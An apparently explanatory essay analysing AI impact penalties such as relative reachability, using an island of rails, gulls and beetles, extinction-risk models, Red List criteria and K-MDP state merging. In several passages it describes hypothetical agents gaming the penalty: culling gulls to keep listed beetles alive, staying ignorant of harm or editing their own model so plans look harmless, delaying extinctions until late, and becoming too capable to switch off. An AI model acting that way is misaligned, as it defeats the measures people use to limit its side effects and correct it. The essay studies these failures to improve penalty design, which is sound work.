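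| Life the animal had left | Share at γ = 0.99 | Share at γ = 0.999 |
|---|---|---|
| One day | 1% | 0.1% |
| 30 days | 26% | 3% |
| One year | 97% | 31% |
| Ten years | Nearly 100% | 97% |

It seems reasonable that killing a beetle on its last day should carry a smaller penalty than killing a young gull. But the discount factor γ also determines how many beetles are worth one gull. If the beetles have 30 days left, the gull has ten years and each time step is a day, the penalty for killing the gull is about the same as for killing four beetles when γ is 0.99, and about 33 when γ is 0.999. Designers may well choose γ for other reasons, such as how far ahead their model can simulate. The length of a time step also matters. If the agent acts once a second and γ is 0.99 per step, an animal with ten minutes to live gets 99.8% of the full weight.

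If the baseline is the starting state, natural deaths count against the agent, so it gains by keeping gulls away from beetles, much as the agent in the Sushi grid gained by taking the dish off the belt. It may gain even more by shooting the gulls. Killing a gull that would have eaten twenty of the listed beetles adds 1 to the penalty but keeps it up to 20 lower for as long as those beetles live. Newly hatched beetles don't offset beetle deaths, since they were not on the list. An inaction baseline removes this incentive.

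### Animals not yet conceived

A description of the world by individual animals has to include animals that don't exist yet, because new ones keep being born. Which of them will ever exist depends on which sperm reaches which egg. Naiff and Goel (2023), in *Low-impact agency*, a review of impact penalties, give a human example in which someone lifts a finger, slightly changing the weather and delaying a conception by seconds. The child then has a different genetic makeup, which changes the future of the world. They add that moral philosophers face the same problem when they try to judge actions by their consequences.

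On the island, the agent walks past a gull, which flies up and mates ten seconds later than it otherwise would have. A different sperm fertilises the egg. The chick that would have hatched now never will, so every state that includes it is unreachable. States with the new chick become reachable, but relative reachability does not count gains. If the penalty counts combinations, this changed conception halves the number of reachable states, just as a death would, and ten such changes bring the penalty to 0.999. The new chick will also eat different beetles, so different beetles will survive to mate. After enough generations, almost none of the animals on the island would have existed if the agent had stayed still.

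Giving each animal its own target works less well here than it did for the fixed list. Suppose that the island has the same beetles for 100 days after the walk as it would have had, and entirely different ones after that. At a daily discount of 0.99, the days after the hundredth have 37% of the total weight, so the walk's penalty, ignoring any changes to the gulls, is the same as for losing about 3,660 beetles. Draining the marsh disturbs the beetles just as much and also removes 40 rails, so its penalty is about 3,700, or 1% more. As the discount factor approaches 1, the distant generations outweigh everything else. Both penalties then reach the full 11,040, because after either action the animals that would have lived in those generations never exist.

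### When every action gets the same penalty

In the parcel example, draining the marsh earns 10% more than walking, and its penalty is now only 1% larger. Doing nothing still has no penalty because it is the baseline. If the penalties are averages over 11,040 animals, the agent does nothing when β is above about 33 and drains the marsh when β is lower, so it never walks.

Lindner and colleagues describe these two outcomes for any environment that is highly sensitive to what the agent does. Unless β is small, the agent does not act, and if β is small, the penalty may not prevent real harm, because it doesn't distinguish harm from chaotic change. They say this matters most when the environment is sensitive to typical actions, such as moving around, which many tasks require. Sensitivity to firing a weapon would be less of a problem, since an agent can do most jobs without firing one. On the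 island, the typical action is walking, and it is enough to change which chicks hatch.

Armstrong and Levinstein also warn that there may be no safe value for the weight. Even the news that the AI had done something might spread and affect economic policy or the development of later AIs. If the AI can predict such effects, it has to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

*Low impact*, an entry by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky in the online encyclopedia Arbital, discusses the same failure. If "impact" means any causal influence, then every action affects everything the agent could influence, since even twitching a thumb exerts a tiny force on distant atoms. The penalty is then at its maximum whatever the agent does, so it doesn't affect the agent's choices. Measuring how far things move, instead of whether they move, doesn't solve the problem in a chaotic system. If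 a butterfly can cause a hurricane a year later, an agent that already disturbs the weather with every step gets no extra penalty for causing a hurricane on purpose.

Arbital adds that this failure might not show up in testing. An agent with a simple model of the world sees few links between its actions and distant events, so the penalty seems to work. If the agent later learns that everything it does affects everything else, the penalty stops distinguishing between actions, possibly after the agent has become too capable for anyone to switch off. For example, designers might test their agent in a simulated marsh where the same chicks hatch on the same days whatever the agent does. The penalty there would be far lower for walking through the marsh than for draining it, but the designers could not conclude that the same would be true in a real marsh.

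### Chaos in real populations

Ecologists call a population *chaotic* if its size fluctuates without ever settling into a repeating pattern and small initial differences grow into large ones. The conception problem arises even without chaos. If an island had exactly 40 rails every year, which rails they were would still depend on who had walked past. Chaos matters for whether a footstep can also change how many animals there are.

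Such chaos appears to be more common in the wild than ecologists long thought. In *Chaos is not rare in natural ecosystems*, Rogers, Johnson and Munch (2022) tested several detection methods on simulated data and then applied the most reliable ones to 172 records of real populations. They classified more than 30% of the records as chaotic. The share was 43% for insects, 18% for birds and 16% for mammals. When they used traditional models, which predict a population's size from its previous size alone, they classified less than 10% of the records as chaotic.

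This result depends so much on the choice of model that it calls for some caution. *Weak signals, strong debates* (2024) used the same database to study whether populations return to a long-term level after a disturbance, and found that the answer depended almost entirely on the model's structure. In *Ecological systems in a modeling perspective*, Lindström (2026) asks whether census data can establish at all that dynamics are nonlinear, as they must be for chaos. Even the famously long records he mentions have only a few hundred data points.

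Experiments and simulations make chaos more plausible for small, fast-breeding organisms. *Asymmetric interactions and feast–famine cycles drive chaos in microbial populations* (2025) reports chaos in a laboratory culture of just two types of *E. coli* that went through repeated cycles of plenty and starvation. Occhipinti, Solidoro and Lazzari (2025) found in *Plankton Communities Behave Chaotically Under Seasonal or Stochastic Temperature Forcings* that random temperature changes could make plankton populations in an ocean model chaotic. A regular seasonal cycle did so only if the populations were already oscillating. The working hypothesis of *Microbiome association diversity reflects proximity to the edge of instability* (2026) is that microbial communities are stable but close to chaos.

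This evidence suggests that the island's beetle numbers are more likely to be chaotic than its rail or gull numbers. If they are, crushing one beetle might change how many beetles there are the following year, as well as which ones. Lindner and colleagues say coarser features don't fully solve the problem, partly because the environment is as sensitive as before and the effects can still show up in those features. They also point out that an advanced AI might benefit from changing its own features to predict better, and its designers would then no longer control how detailed the description is.

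### Comparing probabilities instead of exact futures

The main reply is that a penalty should compare what the agent could predict before acting, rather than the exact futures that would follow. Armstrong and Levinstein give the example of an AI that makes breakfast for a fickle voter on the day of a very close election. Partly because the voter has apricots instead of biscuits, he votes for Alice instead of Bob, and Alice wins. The breakfast had a large effect, but Armstrong and Levinstein don't want it to count as high impact, since many minor events could have swung such a close election. Naiff and Goel likewise argue that when people talk about avoiding side effects, they usually mean effects that someone could predict to some extent.

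The same reasoning applies to the gull. Nobody can predict which sperm will fertilise the egg, with or without the ten-second delay. Each possible chick's tiny chance of hatching is the same whether or not the agent walks past, so the walk makes no predictable difference to any of them.

Relative reachability can already account for chance, but this alone doesn't make it penalize draining the marsh more than walking. Once most of the animals alive today have died, any exact list of living animals has almost no chance of occurring, whatever the agent does. Making such a state impossible therefore barely reduces its reachability. The penalty for both actions is then close to zero, rather than close to the maximum as before.

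Applying probabilities to one animal at a time does separate the two actions. For each possible animal i, including those not yet conceived, let q_i be the chance that it is alive on a given day if the agent does nothing, and p_i the chance if the agent acts. The penalty for that day is

$$\sum_i \max(q_i-p_i,\,0)$$

An inaction rollout then averages this over all later days. For unborn chicks after a walk, p_i and q_i are equal, so the sum is zero. After the marsh is drained, p_i is zero for every possible rail, so the sum is the total of their q_i. That total is 40, the expected number of rails alive that day if the marsh had not been drained.

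The table gives the results for three daily discount factors, assuming that the walk kills one beetle with 30 days left to live, that each culled gull had ten years left, and that the surviving gulls raise enough extra chicks to keep the number of births the same.

| Action | γ = 0.99 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walk across | 0.26 | 0.003 | 0.0003 |
| Cull half the gulls | 500 | 153 | 18 |
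| Drain the marsh | 40 | 40 | 40 |

So this version restores a ranking. Walking gets a far smaller penalty than the other two actions under all three discount factors, and in the parcel example the agent again walks for a range of β. Whether draining the marsh gets a larger penalty than the cull depends on the discount factor, because a culled gull's death stops making a difference after ten years, while the loss of the rails makes a difference on every later day. Draining gets the larger penalty only if a day 120 years from now has more than about 37% of the weight of today.

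The sum accounts for each living gull separately, because the agent has information about which gulls exist, but it depends only on the expected number of unborn animals. For unborn animals, describing the world by individuals is therefore the same as describing it by how many there are.

All of this depends on conceptions being unpredictable. Lindner and colleagues point out that the incentive to do nothing gets stronger as an agent gets better at predicting the detailed consequences of its actions. They don't recommend making the agent worse at prediction, since it has to predict side effects to avoid them. But chaos may limit how well any agent can predict. According to AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), no intelligence could forecast the weather more than about ten days ahead or plan a pinball shot beyond a few bounces, although statistical predictions are often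 still possible. Even an agent far more capable than any person probably couldn't predict which gull chicks will hatch three years from now, but it could estimate how many.

### Harm to unidentified victims

A penalty on foreseeable effects might excuse an agent that causes harm without knowing who will suffer it. Arbital asks whether the penalty would let such an agent release poison into the environment.

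The answer depends on how the penalty combines the probabilities. Suppose the agent spills a poison that will kill 100 of the 1,000 gulls, and nobody can tell which. Each gull's chance of survival falls from 1 to 0.9. Adding up these losses gives a penalty of 100, the same as for shooting 100 particular gulls. Armstrong and Levinstein's formula takes the largest difference instead of the sum. If designers applied it to each gull separately, the penalty would be 0.1 for the spill and 1 for shooting a single gull. A rule that counted only animals more likely than not to die would give the spill no penalty. The objection therefore works against the second and third rules, but not against the sum.

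It is harder to answer when the agent doesn't know that the substance is harmful, because the probabilities in the formula are the agent's own estimates. If the agent thinks there is a 1% chance that the spilled liquid is poisonous, the expected loss is one gull instead of 100. The agent could also keep its penalty low by not finding out. An agent that had never checked whether rails nest in the marsh would be penalized less for draining it than one that had counted the nests. Naiff and Goel warn that an agent penalized according to its own model has an incentive to change the model until its plans look harmless, and they know of little research on the problem.

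## Describing the world by population sizes

A description by population sizes records only how many animals of each species are alive. The state of the island is then three numbers: 40 rails, 1,000 gulls and 10,000 beetles. If the agent walks past a gull and a different chick hatches as a result, there are still 1,000 gulls, so the difference no longer makes any state unreachable.

For the same reason, the agent can swap one animal for another without a penalty. Suppose it shoots 50 gulls and releases 50 captive-bred ones in the same step. The count stays at 1,000 and every population level is as reachable as before, so the penalty is zero. With one target per animal, the penalty would be 50. Under the inaction baseline, the agent could even offset the shooting a year later by releasing the new gulls then, which would bring its penalty back to zero.

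The swap could matter even to someone who cares only about the survival of the species. Forty rails could be 40 young adults, 40 birds too old to breed, or 39 males and one female. They could live in four marshes or in one, where a single fire might kill them all. They could all descend from one pair. A bare count puts all these populations in the same state, whether the birds are well fed or starving.

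Conservationists deal with part of this problem by restricting what they count. The Red List, the International Union for Conservation of Nature (IUCN)'s catalogue of species by extinction risk, uses the number of *mature individuals*. Akçakaya, Milner-Gulland and colleagues (2026), in *Three decades of classifying threatened species*, explain that this number excludes animals too young or too old to breed and allows for an uneven sex ratio. One of the list's criteria also treats each subpopulation separately. The example gives the island's beetle population as 10,000 for convenience, but for many fishes, invertebrates and plants, nobody has population figures of any kind.

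### Recovery as a matter of chance

A single rail cannot sustain a population and a full marsh of rails is safe, but most population sizes lie somewhere between. As IUCN (2012) writes in *IUCN Red List Categories and Criteria*, "Extinction is a chance process." Undiscounted reachability is a probability, so it can account for the chance of extinction.

The simplest model of such chances is a *birth-death process*. Suppose each rail produces young at a rate of 1.1 and dies at a rate of 1.0, independently of the others. (This model ignores sex, so even a lone rail can breed.) The next event in a rail's life is then a death with probability 1/2.1 and a birth with probability 1.1/2.1. Let q be the probability that one rail and all its descendants eventually die out. If the death comes first, the line has ended. If a birth comes first, there are two rails, and both lines have to end, which has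 probability q². So

$$q=\frac{1+1.1\,q^2}{2.1}$$

This equation has two solutions, 1 and 1/1.1, and the smaller one applies when births outpace deaths. A population of N rails dies out only if all N lines do, so its chance of recovery is about

$$1-\left(\frac{1}{1.1}\right)^{N}$$

Strictly, this is the chance that a population with unlimited room never dies out, but it differs by less than 0.01% from the chance of reaching the marsh's limit of 100. The last column of the table averages the loss over every population level from 0 to 100, as relative reachability does, assuming the agent can shoot rails but can't breed them.

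| Rails left | Chance of filling the marsh | Drop compared with 40 rails | Relative reachability penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 0.98 | 0 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.85 | 0.13 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.17 | 0.80 | 0.76 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

The agent now gets most of the penalty when it shoots the birds, not when the last survivor dies of old age years later. The penalty per bird also rises as the birds become scarcer. Killing one rail out of 40 lowers the chance of recovery by 0.002, while killing the last one lowers it by 0.09, or 41 times as much. With the fixed list of individuals, the first death had the largest penalty and later deaths had almost none.

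This is much closer to how people usually think about rare species. If gulls have the same birth and death rates, culling 500 of the 1,000 changes their chance of recovery by far less than one in a billion. Suppose the penalty is the drop in the chance of recovery, added up over the three species. Draining the marsh then has a penalty of 0.98, and walking across the island has almost none, even if it kills a thousand beetles. The agent earns 10 for walking across with a parcel and 11 for draining the marsh first, so it just walks if the penalty weight β is above about 1.02.

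A model that leaves out chance loses all of this. Suppose a population always grows back as long as any birds remain. Every population size is then fully reachable from every number above zero, so the penalty for going from 40 rails to 2 is zero, and the whole penalty falls on the death of the last bird. The method that Krakovna and colleagues used to estimate reachability in their experiments assumes a deterministic world. It records the transitions the agent has encountered and joins them into paths. An agent that had once seen two rails become three, and once seen three become four, would treat growth from two to four as certain.

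The result also depends on the birth rate, which nobody knows exactly. If the rate is 1.5 instead of 1.1, cutting the population from 40 rails to 20 lowers their chance of filling the marsh by only 0.0003. If it is 1.01, the same cut lowers the chance from 0.52 to 0.29. A designer who slightly overestimates the birth rate will therefore get a penalty that barely distinguishes 20 birds from 40.

### Why small populations are worse off than the formula suggests

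The formula assumes that the rails survive and breed independently of one another, but a drought or an oil spill can harm all of them at once. It also ignores the *Allee effect*, in which animals survive or breed less well because there are few of them, for instance because they can't find mates. Suppose the rails' birth rate falls to 0.9 whenever there are fewer than ten. The chance of filling the marsh is then 0.97 from 40 rails, 0.77 from 20 and 0.05 from 2. Halving the population from 40 to 20 now lowers the chance by 0.20 instead of 0.13.

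Population counts also leave out genetic variation. In the standard model, a population loses a fraction 1/(2N) of its genetic variation each generation, where N is the effective number of breeders, so a single pair loses a quarter in one generation. If the rails fall to two and later fill the marsh again, they will still lack the variation they lost. A hundred inbred rails may breed less well than a hundred others, but a description by counts treats them as the same state.

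Akçakaya and colleagues respond to proposals to add genetic criteria to the Red List. They argue that the list measures extinction risk, and that many genetic problems eventually affect birth rates, death rates and population sizes, which the criteria already use. This is a fair reply for assessors who return to a species with new data, but it doesn't help an agent whose model fixes the birth rate at 1.1, because genetic problems can't change that rate in the model.

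Ecologists often estimate these risks by *population viability analysis*, in which they simulate a population many times and see how often it dies out. Because the models are least reliable for the last few animals, ecologists may set a *quasi-extinction threshold* and count the population as lost once it falls below that number. A designer could do the same by grouping all population sizes below ten rails, including zero, into one absorbing cell. The agent would then get the full penalty for reducing the population from ten rails to nine. But the penalty would not protect the remaining nine, since killing them would leave the world in the same cell.

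The Red List has its own thresholds for extinction risk. Its criterion E applies them to a quantitative model's estimate of the probability of extinction in the wild. The online summary *E. Quantitative analysis* lists each threshold as a minimum percentage risk over a given period.

| Category | Chance of extinction | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Critically Endangered | At least 50% | 10 years or 3 generations, whichever is longer |
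| Endangered | At least 20% | 20 years or 5 generations, whichever is longer |
| Vulnerable | At least 10% | 100 years |

The first two periods can't exceed 100 years. If the rails' birth and death rates are per year, the simple birth-death model gives two rails a 75% chance of dying out within ten years, which makes them Critically Endangered. Twenty rails have an 11% chance within 20 years and 15% within 100, so they are Vulnerable. Forty have a 2% chance within 100 years and don't qualify under this criterion. The Red List would still class all three populations as Critically Endangered, because another criterion puts any species with fewer than 50 mature individuals in that category, and a species is listed in the highest category it qualifies for. Under IUCN's rules, a favourable model can't lower the category of a very small population, and designers of a penalty could adopt the same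 rule.

Such risk estimates are hard to check. Akçakaya and colleagues point out that listing a species may prompt people to save it, so its survival doesn't prove the listing wrong. They describe a test in which assessors applied the criteria to pairs of related species, one extinct and one surviving, using data from before the extinction. The assessors put the extinct species in high-threat categories and the survivors in low ones, which suggests that the measurements help predict extinction. However, different assessors interpreted the same evidence very differently.

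### Slow breeders and discounting

With discounting, slow recovery counts as a partial loss. If a seabird population grows by 5% a year and a vole population by 50%, the seabirds need about 14 years to recover from losing half their numbers, and the voles need less than two. With a time step of one month and a discount factor of 0.99, the reachability of the original size is 0.18 for the seabirds and 0.81 for the voles.

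That seems reasonable, since Akçakaya and colleagues note that species with long generations can decline as fast as any others but recover much more slowly. It becomes a problem when discounting is so strong that slow recovery counts for almost nothing. The following table compares the penalties for reducing 40 rails under different assumptions. In the last column, shooting rails takes almost no time, but regrowth takes so long that its reachability is close to zero.

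| Rails left | Recovery uncertain, no discounting | Recovery certain, no discounting | Recovery too slow to count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.09 | 0 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.76 | 0 | 0.38 |
| 0 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.40 |

With very strong discounting, the penalty measures how many birds are missing. Extinction is penalized only twice as much as halving the population, because the formula no longer separates a slow recovery from no recovery. As discounting gets stronger, this problem would appear first for albatrosses, whales and other slow breeders, which are often the animals people worry about most.

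One remedy is to measure time in generations. The Red List scales its periods for measuring declines this way, because a fixed number of years would underestimate the risk to long-lived species. Suppose a seabird generation is ten years, a vole generation is one year, and the discount factor is 0.9 per generation. After each population is halved, the reachability of its original size is about 0.86 for the seabirds and 0.84 for the voles. But people who live beside the colony still wait 14 years for it to regain its original size, and a penalty measured in generations doesn't reflect how long that is in years.

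### The width of the bins

Designers of models with several species usually divide the range of population sizes into *bins*, each of which is a cell, rather than giving every number of animals its own state. A fatal decline within one bin can go unpenalized, as it did when 40 rails and a lone survivor both counted as "present". Designers therefore have to decide where to draw the boundaries between bins.

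Bins of equal width are a poor choice. If the rails have bins of ten, the chance of filling the marsh runs from 0.09 to 0.61 within the lowest bin above zero (1–10) but hardly varies within the highest (91–100). A designer could instead choose bins within which the chance varies by no more than 0.2. With a birth rate of 1.1, this gives 1–2, 3–5, 6–9, 10–16 and 17–100, plus a separate bin for zero. These six bins separate the dangerous declines much better than the original eleven.

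If the measure tracks population size only by bin, the agent can still shoot 83 of 100 rails without a penalty, leaving 17. Shooting the next bird incurs the penalty for leaving the bin, although that bird matters little more than the one before. The boundaries are also right for only one birth rate. An Allee effect or a run of dry years would make some population sizes in the top bin dangerous.

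Red List assessors face a similar problem with maps. IUCN warns that a species seems to occupy a smaller area on a finer map, which shows more of the gaps, so the choice of scale can change its threat category. IUCN says it can't give a strict general rule for choosing the scale. It has since adopted a standard grid of squares two kilometres across for measuring the occupied area. This makes assessments comparable, but it doesn't show that two kilometres is right for every species.

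Broad categories can also delay a response. IUCN (2022) warns in its guidelines for using the criteria that little time may be left if conservation starts only when a species is Critically Endangered. A single boundary just above extinction would be risky for the same reason.

### The sea otter and abalone model

Conservation planners already use decision models whose states are population sizes. A well-studied example concerns sea otters and northern abalone, a large sea snail, off British Columbia. Both are endangered there, and the otters eat the abalone.

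An early version of *Managing Interacting Species*, by Chadès, Martin and colleagues, divided the otter population into ten bins and the abalone density into twenty. The region could support 612 otters, so the lowest bin ran from 0 to 61. A penalty computed from these bins alone would be the same for 61 otters as for none. The rewards would be the same too, since a threatened otter population earned as much as an endangered or vanished one.

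The model includes several things that the birth-death formula leaves out. An oil spill kills 20–40% of the otters once every ten years on average. In most years poachers take 90% of the largest abalone. The manager can reintroduce otters, enforce the ban on poaching, remove some otters, or combine these measures. Nobody had a mathematical model of how many abalone the otters would eat, so Chadès and colleagues tried three guesses. They found no plan that got both species out of danger under any of the three. The best results came from reintroducing otters, then limiting both their numbers and the poaching.

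*Setting realistic recovery targets for two interacting endangered species* (2012) developed the model further and reached a similar conclusion. The otters were likely to recover, but with them present, the abalone couldn't meet even their short-term targets unless poaching fell by half. Some of this may be too pessimistic, as Hakai Institute's *Sea Otter Return Likely Won’t Harm Abalone Recovery* reports that returning otters are unlikely to harm abalone in the long term.

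The 2012 version has 21 levels for otters and 39 for abalone, which makes 819 states. Siddique, Weng and Zimmer (2020), in *Learning Fair Policies in Multiobjective (Deep) Reinforcement Learning*, describe the underlying simulation, which tracks ten age groups of abalone and their survival rates in different places. The planner reduces all this to two numbers, even though two abalone populations with the same total but different ages may have different futures. The planners knew this and solved the problem as if the two numbers were the full state.

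In this model, a relative reachability penalty with discounting would treat reintroducing otters as damage because it makes otter-free states harder to reach, even though bringing otters back is the purpose of the plan. Before the reintroduction, a manager can reach states with or without otters. Afterwards, removal only affects otters above 60% of the number the region can support, so it would take a run of oil spills to get back to a coast with hardly any. To avoid this penalty, designers would have to give such states little or no weight, which requires judging which population sizes are worth keeping within reach.

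### Merging population states for managers

Even 819 states are too many for a person to read through. Ferrer-Mestres, Dietterich and colleagues (2020), in *Solving K-MDPs*, looked for ways to merge them into at most K groups while losing as little as possible. An MDP, or Markov decision process, is the standard model of states, actions and rewards, and a *K-MDP* is one with no more than K states. They measured the loss by applying the plan for the merged model to the original one and finding the state where it does worst:

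$$J(\phi)=\max_{s}\big[V^*(s)-V^{\pi_\phi}(s)\big]$$

Here V*(s) is the best discounted total a manager could achieve from state s, and V with the superscript π_φ is the total the merged plan achieves from s. The most successful of their methods merges two states if they have the same best action and their values fall in the same interval of width d. Wider intervals usually give fewer groups, so a search can adjust d until there are at most K.

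For the otters and abalone, this reduced 819 states to 10 groups with a loss below 2.8%. *Interpretable Solutions for Stochastic Dynamic Programming*, a 2024 follow-up, got down to 5 groups with a loss of 1%. But in a model of invasive mosquitoes with 6,097 states, using 102 groups lost only 0.7%, while with 10 groups the method found no solution. The other methods that found a solution with 10 groups lost over 97%.

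Yang, Cho and Chades (2026), in *Windowed A-K-MDP*, found a flaw in the search for d. The search repeatedly halves a range, assuming that raising d never increases the number of groups. But two states with the same best action and values of 2 and 3 form one group when d is 1.5, two when d is 2 and one again when d is 3. The search can therefore miss a good grouping. Yang and colleagues instead calculate every value of d at which the grouping can change, and where there aren't too many, they test all the groupings within a window around the old answer.

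They tried this on 33 cases from ten models, seven of them ecological. It reduced the loss in 25 cases and left it unchanged in the other 8. It could not do worse, because the old answer is always one of the candidates. For the Gouldian finch, an Australian bird, the loss with 13 groups fell from 14.4 to zero. For the otters and abalone with 50 groups, it fell from about 1.4% to 0.2% of the highest value. By pooling the groupings from searches with different limits, they also found one with six groups and no loss. Its plan matches the original in all 819 states.

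Yang and colleagues judge a grouping by its worst state because an average could hide a large loss in a rare but critical state. A nearly extinct population is such a state, so an impact penalty that averaged its errors over ordinary years could hide a large error there.

### Whether merging preserves reachability

Neither Yang and colleagues nor Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues tested whether the merged states preserve reachability, and a grouping that is perfect for management can still be useless for measuring it. Suppose a manager can either shoot rails or leave them alone, and gets a reward of 1 once there are 100 rails. Leaving them alone is best whether there is one rail or 99, so the manager loses nothing by using just two groups, "absent" and "present", even though the "present" group again hides a fatal decline. A search for groupings that stops as soon as the loss is zero could therefore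 stop at these two.

Keeping the value intervals narrow solves this for a single target. If the only reward is 1 for filling the marsh, merging by value is the same as merging by the chance of recovery. With d set to 0.2, the method gives exactly the bins 1–2, 3–5, 6–9, 10–16 and 17–100. The designer then has to limit d directly, because a low J doesn't guarantee narrow intervals.

Relative reachability has many targets, however, and each needs its own grouping. A description that covers six species with six bins each has up to 46,656 cells, and more if the species affect each other's chances. Merging states by a single reward for all species can't replace these separate groupings, because it can hide the loss of a species. The 2012 model's reward is the lower of the otter score and the abalone score. If the abalone died out for good and their score stayed at zero, every state would have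 a value of zero from then on, whatever happened to the otters. The method would put all those states in one group, and an agent that used the grouping for its penalty could then kill the otters without penalty.

Even with well-chosen bins, reachability has to be computed from the original model, because averaging the states in a bin hides differences between them. Ferrer-Mestres and colleagues weight every state in a group equally. If each step is one birth or death, the merged model of the rails gives the 1–2 bin a 0.24 chance of reaching the top bin. The true chance is 0.22 for two rails and 0.11 for one, so merging roughly doubles the estimate for a single rail.

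This limits how much K-MDPs can help with an impact penalty. Designers still have to build and solve the full model before the methods can merge any states, but the resulting description is short enough to check. Someone who knows rails could look at six bins and point out that 17 birds in one marsh are not in the same position as 100.

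## Describing the world by which species are present

A species list drops every boundary between the rail bins except the one at zero. It marks each species as "present" or "absent", and each way of filling in the whole list is one state of the world. The island's rails, gulls and beetles give 2³, or eight, states. This example assumes that the agent could exterminate any of the three species, that no species can return once it has gone, and that reachability is undiscounted.

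Neither walking across the island nor culling half the gulls then carries a penalty, because all three species are still there afterwards. Draining the marsh makes the four states with rails unreachable, so its penalty is 4/8, or 1/2. In the parcel example, where draining the marsh earns the agent 1 extra reward, any penalty weight β above 2 makes it walk, regardless of how many beetles it treads on. The designers don't need to know any birth rates, or even how many animals there are.

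Settling foreign ducks doesn't make up for losing the rails, since relative reachability ignores gains. Adding the ducks can even increase the penalty. Suppose ducks have an entry too, and nobody can remove them once they settle. Draining the marsh and settling ducks then rules out every state that has rails or lacks ducks, which is 12 of the 16, so the penalty is 3/4. Settling ducks without draining the marsh has a penalty of 1/2, the same as wiping out the rails. That might be about right for rats, but a harmless moth would get the same penalty.

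### Successive extinctions

Each extinction halves the number of states the agent can still reach, as each death did on the fixed list of animals. Under the stepwise baseline, the penalty for the k-th extinction is therefore 2^(−k), whatever the length of the list. The first extinction has a penalty of 1/2, the second 1/4 and the tenth about 0.001. The penalties for all later extinctions add up to less than the penalty for the first.

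This makes it hard to choose β. Suppose each of ten islands has a marsh with its own species of rail, and the agent earns 1 for every marsh it drains. A β of 2.1 is enough to make draining a single marsh a net loss. But an agent that plans ahead would drain all ten, because it would earn 10 and the penalties would total less than 2.1. β has to be slightly above 10 to deter it.

Even that works only while all ten species are alive. If farmers have already drained five of the marshes, those five extinctions are part of the baseline, and the agent's first extinction is the sixth on the list. With β at 11, draining the other five marshes would earn the agent a reward of 5 and a penalty of only about 0.33. The penalty therefore gives the least protection where the most species have already died out. If only one rail species were left, protecting it would require a β above 1,024. With all ten species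 alive, an agent with that β would refuse to eradicate a parasite found only on these islands unless the reward for doing so was more than 512.

The calculation assumes that species survive or die out independently. Suppose a feather louse lives only on the island's rails and has its own entry in the list. The state "louse but no rails" was never reachable, but it still counts in the average. Draining the marsh rules out "rails with lice" and "rails without lice", which are two of the four combinations. The penalty is therefore 1/2, the same as if the louse weren't on the list, even though the louse also goes extinct.

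With the starting state as a fixed baseline, the agent is penalized at every later step for everything lost so far. After k extinctions the penalty per step is 1 − 2^(−k). The tenth extinction raises it from 0.998 to 0.999, which adds about 1 to the total penalty over a thousand steps, but almost nothing if the extinction happens near the end of the task. The agent therefore does best to leave extinctions until late. At any given step, the first extinction still adds 512 times as much penalty as the tenth. The agent would also interfere with extinctions that other people cause, even if everyone had agreed to eradicate the parasite.

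As with individual animals, averaging only over the states still reachable would stop the penalty from falling, and so would adding up the losses species by species. With either change, the measure would still ignore any difference that doesn't affect which species are present.

### Species that are present but dying out

In 1998, about 300 Sumatran rhinos were thought to exist. Hindustan Times' *Africa's rhinos often get spotlight* puts the number in 2026 at fewer than 50, in many small groups across two islands, where some animals have little or no chance of meeting another rhino. A list of which species are present has the same entry for both years, so an impact measure based on that list would have given an agent no penalty at the time for killing the missing 250.

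The northern white rhino has declined further. Tunstall, Kock and colleagues noted in *Evaluating recovery potential of the northern white rhinoceros from cryopreserved somatic cells* (2018) that the last male had recently died, leaving two females. Both were still alive in 2026, at the Ol Pejeta Conservancy in Kenya. Biologists call this *functional extinction*, meaning that a species still has living members but can no longer sustain itself or play its ecological role. Discover Magazine's *New Northern White Rhino Embryo Created as Only Two Females Remain* describes it as the point where a species cannot recover without human help.

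BioRescue, an international group of scientists, is providing such help by collecting eggs from one of the females, Fatu, and fertilising them with frozen sperm from dead males. The group had made 39 embryos by April 2026, according to Safari Park Dvůr Králové's *New embryo boosts survival chances for the Northern White Rhino* (2026). BioRescue (2026) reports that it placed embryos in southern white rhino surrogates three times in the second half of 2025, but that none of the transfers led to a long-term pregnancy.

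If an agent had shot the last male, the species would still have been correctly listed as "present" for more than eight years. Relative reachability measures whether the agent can get to a state, not whether it can stay there, so a doomed species counts as fully reachable until its last member dies. Inaction rollouts do register the loss if the simulation tracks the animals themselves. Suppose the species dies out L days after the action and would otherwise have survived. The species lists in the two simulated futures match for L days and differ every day after that, so with a daily discount factor γ, the penalty for a first extinction is γ^L/2.

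| Time until the species dies out | γ = 0.999 | γ = 0.9999 | γ = 0.99999 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 8 years | 0.03 | 0.37 | 0.49 |
| 30 years | 0.00001 | 0.17 | 0.45 |
| 100 years | Practically 0 | 0.01 | 0.35 |

Ecologists use *extinction debt* for extinctions that past damage has made inevitable but that haven't happened yet. Suppose a tree on the island sprouts only from seeds that have passed through a rail, and the trees live for a century. Once the rails are gone, no new trees grow, but the old ones keep the species on the list for another hundred years. With γ at 0.999, the agent gets almost no penalty for the trees' extinction. Slower extinctions incur smaller penalties, so long-lived species get the least protection.

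Designers could instead define "present" as "able to sustain itself without help". The penalty would then fall on the action that left the species unable to recover. But the northern white rhino would already count as absent, so shooting the two females would carry no penalty, even though the group makes new embryos from Fatu's eggs. A third entry, "alive but not self-sustaining", would cover this case, but it would turn the list back into a description with population bins.

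### The area that an entry covers

Whether a species counts as present also depends on the area the list covers. The *Hindustan Times* article describes an encounter with a Sumatran rhino at a conservation centre in Malaysian Borneo in 1998, but all the survivors are now in Indonesia. The species would have disappeared from a list for Malaysia but not from a list for the whole world. Kiarie's *The Last Two* names five countries where northern white rhinos once lived. Separate lists for those countries would have recorded five losses, while a world list would have recorded none.

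Whether a local loss is penalized also depends on whether the agent could restock the area from elsewhere. The table applies the stepwise baseline to a species that dies out in five regions, one after another. It assumes the agent could exterminate the species in any region.

| Region where it dies out | One entry for all regions | Five entries, no restocking | Five entries, restocking possible |
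|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Second | 0 | 1/4 | 0 |
| Third | 0 | 1/8 | 0 |
| Fourth | 0 | 1/16 | 0 |
| Fifth | 1/2 | 1/32 | 31/32 |

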